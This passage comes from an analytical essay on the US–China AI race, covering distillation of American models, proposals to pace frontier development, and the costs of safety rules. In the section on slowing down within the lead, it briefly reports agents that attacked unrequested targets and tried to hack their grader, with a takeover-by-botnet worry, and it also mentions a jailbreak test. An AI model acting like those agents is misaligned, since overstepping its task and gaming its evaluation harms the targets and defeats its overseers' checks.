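Beijing has not pushed other companies to follow him. On 1 August the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, defended distillation as a legitimate technique that keeps AI open to the world. AI Under Heaven suggests that the leadership may be accepting dependence for now to become self-reliant. Many of ByteDance's rivals also have less money and time, and a former ByteDance researcher told the newsletter that some laboratories distil Claude "just to be fast".

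American companies may force Chinese developers to work without distillation anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI are making distillation harder, and Hindustan Times warns that they may regret it. In the model above, blocking distillation lowers *k*, which widens the American lead. It would backfire only if it also raised *h*, by pushing Chinese developers to get much better at original research. The warning is plausible, but ByteDance's experience so far shows the disadvantages of working alone more clearly than the benefits.

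Recursive self-improvement could make the analogy fail. Some researchers at Chinese laboratories think it will require sophisticated infrastructure that companies accustomed to distilling will not have. If they are right, the leader would pull away. AI Under Heaven raises the opposite possibility, that if a Chinese laboratory distilled a system that could improve itself, China would never need to copy again.

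### Racing out of fear

The incentive argument concerns what Chinese leaders and companies would want to do. It also has several premises:

1. Each government pushes AI forward partly because it fears what the other would do with a lead.
2. Each judges the other's intentions by how fast it moves.
3. Beijing would notice American restraint and believe that it was real.
4. Fear accounts for so much of China's effort that less fear would mean slower development.

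Arbel and Tokson defend the first two with the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. When one country takes steps to protect itself, the other sees preparations for attack and responds in kind, which leaves both less safe. They argue that talk of an AI race can create the rivalry it claims to describe, because each round of investment is taken as further proof that the race is real. They also see a danger of war, because a country that believed its rival was about to neutralise its defences might strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons.

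This mechanism is plausible, and it explains why dropping the language of a race might help even without a treaty. But Arbel and Tokson don't give a case in which Beijing sped up because of something Washington did, or slowed down because Washington showed restraint. Support for that part of the argument has to come from historical cases and formal models of races.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, pays more attention to the Chinese side. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight now, win the race, and write the rules afterwards. He thinks it makes three false promises.

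The first is a lasting technological lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the top American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though American AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024 and Chinese ones $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling computing costs, open publication, leaks, and researchers taking their knowledge to new jobs.

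But the convergence did not continue at that rate. Global Times cites a gap of 2.7% for March 2026 from a similar leaderboard, with American developers still ahead. Each American advance gives only a few months' lead, but new ones have kept coming. Abiri's evidence undermines the plan to win first and regulate later, because the lead is never safe, but it is a weaker objection to the view that the United States must simply keep advancing.

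The second promise is that deregulation speeds up innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability, that investment flows towards regulated markets, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. This is a fairly good defence of testing standards or clear liability rules, but not of a cap on training compute, because a cap is meant to slow developers down. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the dependence argument, because if American rules don't slow American developers, the Chinese developers who depend on them have no reason to slow down either.

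The third is greater national security. Abiri expects deregulation to first give adversaries better tools for information warfare, then help small groups make biological weapons, and finally lead governments to deploy systems nobody can control. American rules would leave some of this danger in place, because Chinese open-weight models would remain available. But they would apply to the strongest systems, which are currently American.

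None of these three replies requires Beijing to do anything. Abiri sets aside whether the countries could cooperate and considers only whether deregulation makes a country safer. If he is right that it doesn't, the United States should regulate even if China keeps racing. He also makes an argument about incentives. He thinks each government loosens its rules for fear of the other, which leaves both more vulnerable.

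As evidence that Beijing behaves this way, he cites the softened rules of July 2023 and an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. He concedes that the evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Beijing relaxed the draft because it wanted a profitable AI industry.

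### Who spreads the fear, and whether Beijing shares it

In a 2023 analysis, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, reported that technology companies, their lobby groups and former defence officials in Washington had used talk of a race with China to oppose antitrust and privacy laws and to ask for public money. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the line that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google and others argued that antitrust bills threatened national security. Former senior defence officials soon made the same argument in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that were linked to or funded by large technology companies. Meanwhile, Beijing was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent.

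Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a later period, when officials began to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Some came to believe it was near, would arrive suddenly, and would let whoever built it first dominate for good. On those assumptions, stopping China from building it first mattered more than almost anything else.

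These accounts don't show that Chinese competition is harmless, because a company can profit from a warning that is true. Company positions also change. In March 2025, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It also argued then that state rules could weaken national security, but fifteen months later it asked for mandatory testing.

AI Now's account is also a problem for the incentive argument. If American companies race mainly for profit and use China as a justification, a more cautious China would not slow them much. US restraint may likewise do little to slow Chinese laboratories, since they compete fiercely with one another for customers. Qian regards the American worry about China as more psychological than based on measured capability, which suggests that better evidence about the gap might not remove it.

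Beijing may have reasons for developing AI that American restraint would not affect. Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as alternating between control and growth, depending on how the leadership views the country's technology and economy. A government that wants AI to raise productivity would want it just as much if American companies waited six months, and might see a chance to win their customers. Prestige could also become a stronger motive, since being first is worth more when it is within reach. But if leaders feel freer to tighten domestic AI rules when China is doing well, a smaller American lead might slow Chinese development without reducing anyone's fear. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that describing AI development as a race obscures the differences between the two countries' aims.

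After the reaction to Amodei's proposal, it looks even less likely that Beijing would believe in American restraint. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a summary of Chinese commentary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying, "No company will actually slow down." He thinks American companies want others to slow down while they keep going. These are commentators in state media, and Chinese leaders may say something different to one another. But the commentators had a specific reason to be suspicious, because Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with calls for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, both aimed at China.

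Chip controls and measures against distillation protect the US lead, which makes it safer for the United States to slow down alone. But they also give Beijing more reason to fear that Washington wants to hold China back, and more reason to build an industry that doesn't need American technology. This conflict is hard to avoid for anyone who argues both that the US lead makes restraint safer and that restraint would weaken China's reasons to race.

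## Views between the two

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) reflects this conflict between speed and restraint, proposing that the United States slow down, but by no more than its lead over China. Others avoid choosing between the two. Some think modest safety rules burden developers too little to affect the race, and others point out that China caught up while also regulating AI.

### Slowing down within the lead

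Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

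Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. Today's models do show it. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, provided developers spent it on alignment. They would keep training models during that time.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that others could verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic has committed to this step on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian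 ones.

An agreement among companies would probably need the government's help. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat such an agreement as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing antitrust exemptions give only partial protection. David Sacks's advice to the labs to go ahead without asking permission was therefore safer for one company than for several acting together. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei has since set out five elements that he thinks any effective AI law needs.

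In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei reasons that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Suppose the lead is *L* months, and Chinese developers lose *d* months of progress for each month that American developers lose, where *d* is less than 1. The United States can then lose *L*/(1 − *d*) months of progress before China catches up. With a seven-month lead, that is seven months if China does not slow down, and 14 if China loses half as much progress as the United States.

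The present lead is therefore too short for the year or two that Amodei wants, unless China slows down too. Even with the two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased models, the lead is only about nine months. An agreement with Beijing or a longer lead could provide the remaining time.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued for a longer US lead in May, four months before Amodei called for a slowdown. It argues that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In a close race, it says, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. A longer lead would also give Americans more influence over safety in China, where only three of 13 top labs had published any safety evaluation results. The paper cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious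 requests after a common jailbreak (a way to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models tested.

These figures suggest that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, but they don't show that American developers could achieve a lead of 12 months or more. Anthropic bases that forecast mainly on compute, citing an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But American developers already have far more compute, and their lead has averaged about seven months. A longer lead therefore depends heavily on stopping distillation and chip smuggling. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, since Chinese developers distil its models.

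The United States can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding China back, but only holding China back fits with pacing. Qian notes that people who want a wider gap would also push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to keep in check.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that compute is a more durable American advantage than the lead in months, which he considers the wrong thing to protect. He puts the compute advantage at nine to one. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. The speed advantage is smaller because doubling the number of experiments does not double the pace of discovery. If he is right, the United States could give up some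 of its lead and still move faster than China afterwards. For example, it could use twice as much compute as China for AI research and put the rest into safety, security and running AI for customers. All of this assumes that export controls hold.

### The Institute for Progress conditions

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found the word "pacing" too vague to guide policy. Its report proposes that experts first specify which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as safety research, protection against attacks, or wider use of existing AI.

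Capabilities might still improve much faster under this plan than they do today. IFP wants to avoid daily jumps as large as Mythos. A threshold also makes it easier for people with different forecasts to agree, because those who doubt that automated research will speed up progress can accept a limit they expect nobody to reach.

IFP says that any measure the government takes now should meet five conditions:

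1. It targets only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research turns out to be safe.
4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

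The fourth condition matters most for China. A cap on research that applied only in the United States would fail it unless Chinese developers slowed by a similar amount, and IFP warns that enforcement at home alone could put American companies behind Chinese ones. It therefore wants Congress to impose only light legal duties on developers, covering disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection. IFP also wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, tighter chip controls, and research into how to verify an international agreement.

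IFP is therefore less committed to slowing down than Amodei is. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They mainly want the government to be able to act if the danger becomes clear, because they fear that an unprepared government would resort to a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

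### Whether any lead would be enough

Qian objects that people who want a longer lead before slowing down will never decide that their lead is long enough. Their policies imply that a larger lead is always better, so Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

One reason is that people worry not only about the gap between models but also about China's engineers, electricity and data, and its success in selling AI, spreading open-weight models and putting AI to use. Qian thinks many of these worries are mistaken or irrelevant. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into useful compute. Similarly, some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at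 one in 2025. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a related complaint about Amodei's essay, asking which capabilities the lead should cover, how large it should be and how long it should last.

A few people give figures for the US lead, but not for how large a lead would be enough. Sacks estimated the present lead at six to nine months and used that estimate to argue against delay. Anthropic thinks better controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei's rule needs no minimum, since even a short lead would permit a short slowdown. But if the United States used up its whole lead, it would end up in the close race that Anthropic's own paper warns about, so it would have to keep part of the lead in reserve and could slow down only by the remainder. With a lead of nine months and a reserve of six, for instance, American developers could give up three months.

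Qian's question is about the size of that reserve, and Amodei does not answer it when he calls for a lead "as large as possible." Parrack comes closest when he suggests spending twice as much as China on research. He offers this as an example, but it gives policymakers a target, though they would need to know what Chinese labs spend.

Recent history partly supports Qian. In 2023, Chinese researchers put the gap at two or three years, at least as long as the lead Anthropic now hopes for, yet Altman was already warning that regulation might help China. But the dangers seemed more distant then, so there was less reason to give up any of the lead. A better test would be whether the same people changed their minds about regulation if private tests showed the gap growing to 18 months.

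Any limit based on the American lead also depends on measuring it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Outside estimates of the lead range from three to eight months, so a slowdown that set American developers back seven months could leave them a month ahead or four months behind if China kept its speed. Slowdowns are also hard to observe. Amodei cites Cold War missile limits as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

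### Whether the cost is too small to matter

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks much of this worry is misplaced because the safety rules under discussion would cost little. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. The newer figure for the top labs is about sixteenfold, which would strengthen his case.

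He then estimates the cost of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal, using the tests they require for dangerous abilities as an example. He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train GPT-6. The tests would then add at most 0.1% to the cost of training.

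People at AI labs told Alexander that complexity, staffing and delay would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested that regulation would add 1% to training costs in total. He adds another 1% for the rules he expects safety advocates to ask for next: outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. With a 2% increase, American developers could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times.

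If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, and multiplying compute by the same factor always adds the same amount of time, a 2% increase in costs shortens the lead by only three to six days. Alexander admits that he might be wrong by a factor of ten. A 10% increase would still shorten it by only about two weeks to a month. He thinks selling advanced chips to China would do far more harm, because it could cut the tenfold advantage to about twofold.

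Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of this but doubts the 1% figure. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that one cannot separate safety work from the rest of a company and add up its budget. Engineers have to wait for approvals and change their plans, and he thinks some of the most sought-after young researchers may prefer to work where there is less compliance. He gives the example of Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department, but he thinks the strain on the business is far greater than that share suggests.

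He is probably right that direct costs understate the burden, but the example does not show by how much, and a legal department deals with far more than one safety law. He also accepts that Facebook's lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify the slowdown. His more important point is that rules tend to grow, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Alexander's figure covers a law's cost when it passes, and that cost may rise after the first accident.

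Alexander and Krishnan disagree less about the bills Alexander discusses than the titles of their pieces suggest. Krishnan thinks most current proposals do not yet put the United States at serious risk of falling behind, and he sees some value in transparency, whistleblower protection and testing before release. American developers have stayed ahead since SB 53 took effect, which fits Alexander's estimate, but SB 53 is only one mild state law.

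However, these are mostly disclosure laws, so Alexander's calculation has little bearing on strict regulation. A compulsory six-month wait uses almost no compute but delays a public release by six months, and a cap on training compute reduces the advantage his calculation starts from. Alexander himself concedes that much stronger rules could one day slow American AI substantially, and he says that most people who want a pause want one that includes China.

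Krishnan's argument applies best to rules that require an official's approval before developers move from one stage to the next, such as licensing, or that leave developers unsure what they have to prove. It applies less to a clear cap, which may slow a company a great deal but require little legal work. Friction also matters more during recursive self-improvement, when a delay of a few weeks can mean much less progress. Krishnan doesn't consider recursive self-improvement without human involvement very likely.

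### Whether regulation and speed can go together

Matt Sheehan, who made the water-skier comparison, also disputes the claim that strict rules make a country fall behind in the race. He argued in 2026 that China narrowed the gap under several years of strict rules. The timing is consistent with his argument, as the American advantage on Chatbot Arena fell sharply after Beijing introduced its chatbot rules in 2023.

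The usual reply is that Chinese rules govern content and deployment more than training. They control what a chatbot may say and when a company may offer it to the public, but a developer can train its next model while it waits for approval. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, points out that the Chinese state routinely censors video games to protect public morals but has not tried to slow AI research. China's record is therefore useful evidence about approval before release, which the United States might adopt, but it provides little evidence about a cap on compute or on automated research.

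Sheehan's water-skier comparison also weakens this argument. If American progress pulls Chinese developers along, they can keep up under rules that might slow American developers more, because the United States has no country ahead of it to follow. China might also have caught up faster without its rules.

American supporters of regulation make a different argument about adoption. Wang and Bequelin, in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, accept that democratic oversight can slow the rollout of AI but think it can also speed up adoption, because hospitals, schools and police forces want systems that people can trust and whose decisions they can challenge. Alexander expects the opposite from Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires yearly checks for discrimination. He thinks it would scare small businesses and nonprofits away from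 AI, when adoption is where China hopes to win. Neither side offers figures on adoption, and faster adoption would not by itself make frontier models better.

Some rules might directly protect the US lead. Alexander notes that SB 53 requires developers to report how they secure unreleased models, and that good security both contains dangerous AI and keeps out Chinese spies. Krishnan replies that the labs already guard models worth billions of dollars, and that theft does not seem to be driving Chinese progress. But Parrack cites research by the think tank RAND finding that frontier labs are not on track to withstand an attack by a state. If that is right, a security requirement could protect the US lead more than it reduces it.

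Parrack also gives a reason why pacing might do little to slow even frontier research. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. These setbacks show that accidents cause delays, but they don't show that a rule would have prevented the accidents, because the pauses and the cancelled release were themselves precautions. A compulsory 30-day test would avoid slowing developers overall only if it prevented an average of at least 30 days of such setbacks per model.

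## How much Chinese developers learn from American models

The water-skier comparison holds only if much of China's progress comes from American models. If the share is small, Chinese developers would keep most of their speed while American rules slowed their rivals. In the best-known attempt to measure it, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that distillation puts Chinese models about six and a half months ahead of where their developers' chips alone would put them.

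### Why a follower learns cheaply

Toner (2026), who co-wrote the 2023 Foreign Affairs article on Chinese AI, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that the amount of high-quality training data largely determines how advanced a model becomes. Researchers therefore look for ways to produce such data automatically, such as distillation.

"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible output. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the information this requires, so outside developers can train only on the text those models produce. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert therefore prefers the term "synthetic data".

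The text is valuable because the leader has already done the trial and error behind it. If a model in reinforcement learning solves a problem once in 50 attempts, the leader has to generate and check about 50 attempts for every success. Once training has made the model reliable, a follower can get a worked solution with a single request. The follower also avoids some of the work of building environments, which are the practice tasks with automatic checks in which a model learns.

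DeepSeek's results show how much a small model can gain from training on a stronger model's outputs. According to Hindustan Times, one small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. Epoch AI compared several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that had been trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

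A developer therefore needs a lot of computing power of its own to learn much from an American model. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) use this as an argument for chip controls in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, since a developer that can only train small models also gains less from learning from a large American one.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese company has learned a skill from an American model, other Chinese developers can distil it from that company's model without querying the American one. Distilling an American model also uses computing power in American data centres, which leaves scarce Chinese chips free for other work.

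### What else a follower gains

Drafting includes distillation, but a follower also saves money by using methods that others have published or shown to work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. DeepSeek similarly followed OpenAI's o1 with R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

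Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A developer that learns of a new method still has to make it work and train a model with it, which takes months. American laboratories can also adopt Chinese ideas, especially when the Chinese models are open, so copying narrows the gap only if it helps Chinese developers more than American ones.

Developers that wait also pay less for training materials. ChinaTalk reports that frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and environments, which are often sold more widely and at far lower prices months later. A laboratory that waited and paid a tenth of the price could get the same training results as an otherwise identical one that bought early, and spend the difference on something else.

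Chinese developers also learn from one another. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people familiar with the industry, who say that DeepSeek releases a base model near the frontier and other companies improve it once the right inputs become accessible. They do this through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This account is second-hand, but it would explain why several Chinese companies reach a similar level at about the same time. It would also mean that these companies depend on DeepSeek's original work as well as on American models.

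### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP starts with the roughly sixteenfold American advantage in compute, a figure that already includes the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. It concludes, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that this advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about 6.5 months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

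These figures fit a simple rule. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of months, the expected lead is

lead = *b* × log₂(*R*)

where *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese compute and *b* is the number of months per doubling. Sixteen is four doublings, so a 13-month lead makes *b* equal to 3.25. A gain of 6.5 months is then worth two doublings, or four times as much compute. That matches the comparison in 80,000 Hours, which likens the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

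The two published accounts of the estimate differ on how its final step was derived. 80,000 Hours explains the difference between the expected and observed gaps by distillation. If the effect was derived that way, the 6.5 months would also include anything else that helps Chinese developers, such as better algorithms or practice for public tests. ChinaTalk reports that IFP calibrated the effect against separate evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and adds that such evidence is scarce. If IFP calibrated the effect first and the result then matched the difference between the gaps, the estimate is much stronger.

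Neither account gives an error range, but the formula can show how much the answer changes with the inputs. Fist and colleagues put the compute advantage at about ten to one, and Parrack puts it at nine to one. Most recent measurements of the public gap fall between three and eight months.

| US compute advantage | Lead expected from compute | Left to explain if the gap is 4 months | If it is 6.5 months | If it is 8 months |
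|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10.3 months | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 to 1 | 10.8 months | 6.8 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 9 | 6.5 | 5 |

Even if the formula is right, distillation could therefore contribute anywhere from about two to nine months. Private tests tend to find a larger gap, which pushes the estimate towards the lower end. Including ChinaTalk's extra two months for unreleased American models would also lower it, reducing IFP's figure from 6.5 months to 4.5.

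It is also unclear whether to compare whole industries or individual laboratories. Parrack's compute ratio between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart is only 3.5 to one, which would give a lead of just under six months by the same formula. Compute would then explain almost the whole observed gap and leave nothing for distillation to explain. A ratio between industries probably overstates the advantage behind any single model, but a ratio between two laboratories leaves out the ideas and data each gets from the rest of its industry.

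### Other estimates of the effect

Most other estimates are close to IFP's. Fist and colleagues, who also wrote for IFP, reported in August that the American lead was about eight months and that countering distillation could add about seven, a figure they credit to a US industry estimate. But they combined this with a tenfold compute advantage. The total of 15 months implies about 4.5 months per doubling of compute, and at that rate a sixteenfold advantage would give an 18-month lead. IFP's two sets of figures agree on distillation but differ on how much compute matters.

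Saif Khan, who co-wrote the August report, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The article puts the current gap at three to six months, so by his estimate distillation could be saving Chinese developers nearly that much time. His estimate is close to IFP's, but it isn't independent confirmation because much the same group of people produced both.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed to approach frontier performance several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A three- to sixfold reduction would equal about five to eight months on IFP's slope. One of Epoch AI's examples is Olmo 3, an open American model that outperformed the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit. It also relies on the R1 experiments,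 and calls its evidence patchy.

ChinaTalk estimates that the full benefit of drafting is somewhat more than the IFP figure of 6.5 months, which leaves out cheaper data, stolen secrets and news of promising techniques. It concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of these benefits. In March 2025, well before these calculations, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said it was unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive export controls, according to Fortune (2025).

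A reasonable estimate is that learning from American models saves Chinese developers roughly three to seven months. That would be a large part of their three-to-eight-month lag behind US developers, but the published figures agree so closely that they look more certain than they are.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Most of the direct evidence that Chinese developers copy American models comes from the companies that make those models. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

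In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba collected over 151 million of them in three months. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba's requests focused on software engineering and long tasks, while MiniMax's requests in February had focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision.

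Other American companies have made similar accusations. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* recounts that OpenAI reported attempts to use ChatGPT to recreate the whole process of training a model.

These figures show that several leading Chinese companies thought answers from American models were worth collecting on a large scale. Lambert's estimates suggest the amounts were large enough to matter. He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the February total for MiniMax and Moonshot at 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, about 20 billion tokens were enough for one stage of training Olmo 3, which he helped build.

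But the number of messages does not measure how much a model improved. Lambert notes that developers use models like Claude for much routine work, such as cleaning and sorting existing data, and that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. DeepSeek still stayed close to the frontier, so copying Claude was probably not the main source of its progress. It may have learned from other American models, whose makers have published fewer details.

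The rise from 16 million to 180 million is also weaker evidence of growth than it looks, because the two disclosures cover different companies and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the practice.

Chinese sources offer some independent evidence. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other records found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Much of this work transfers selected skills to small models that are cheap to run in factories and offices. The review shows how common the technique is, but does little to explain how China's best models come within months of the frontier.

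Hindustan Times also reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Distillation could explain this, but so could training on the many AI-written pages on the internet.

### The case that distillation matters less

Lambert does not think distillation is crucial to Chinese laboratories' post-training results, and he doubts that anyone can easily express its effect in months. His main reason is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace them. Chinese papers also convince him that the laboratories that published them have excellent systems for this kind of training.

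Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks distilled examples mostly give a model a start, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that this start is optional by training one version with reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples of reasoning. The method worked, though less efficiently and with some odd results.

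That inefficiency matters more to a developer with few chips. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, a few good examples that raise its success rate to one in ten would cut the average number of attempts per success from 1,000 to ten. Millidge replies that the difficulty of getting a first success rarely holds developers back. He thinks it is harder to build varied tasks that a model can't pass by cheating, and each laboratory has to do that for itself.

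He also thinks human experts could replace American models as a source of training data. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning, which he considers distilling from humans. China has plenty of people who could do the same work, but its developers, like Zyphra, use models because they are cheaper and easier to deal with. The argument is persuasive about what China could do after a year or two. It is less persuasive about the first months after a cutoff, because Chinese companies would still be hiring the experts and ByteDance fell behind when it stopped distilling.

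Even if Lambert's and Millidge's technical points are right, distillation could save a developer substantial time and compute. A developer that has to do its own reinforcement learning can still save months on the earlier stages. Epoch AI accepts the same limit on distillation but expects it to cut a follower's compute needs by a factor of several.

Chinese progress in efficiency is another reason to question IFP's estimate. Allen called some of DeepSeek's innovations "genuinely new" but noted that American developers had found others independently. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on efficient models, citing DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention as an example. Even Anthropic names talent as one reason Chinese models come close to American ones.

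If Chinese developers got twice as much out of each chip as American developers do, the difference would be worth 3.25 months on IFP's slope, half of what IFP attributes to distillation. But only a lasting difference in efficiency counts, and Epoch AI sees little reason to expect one. A shortage of chips may push developers towards risky ideas that save compute, but companies with more chips can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Most of the major advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

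Distillation may also make Chinese models look better than they are. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April memo that copied models match American ones on "select benchmarks", according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do better on particular tests than in general. If so, part of the apparent benefit would disappear on tests that developers have not seen, which is another reason to prefer the lower half of the range.

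### The defences of autumn 2026

American companies began to coordinate against distillation in the spring. According to Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded to work on safety. In August researchers found a flaw that exposed the models' private reasoning to Chinese firms, and stronger technical measures followed in the autumn.

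Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to flag suspicious requests. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

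Both companies measured their own defences, and no outside group has confirmed the results. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so a percentage is hard for even the company to verify. It expects the measures to reduce its revenue by perhaps 5% to 7% and warns that they may not work for long.

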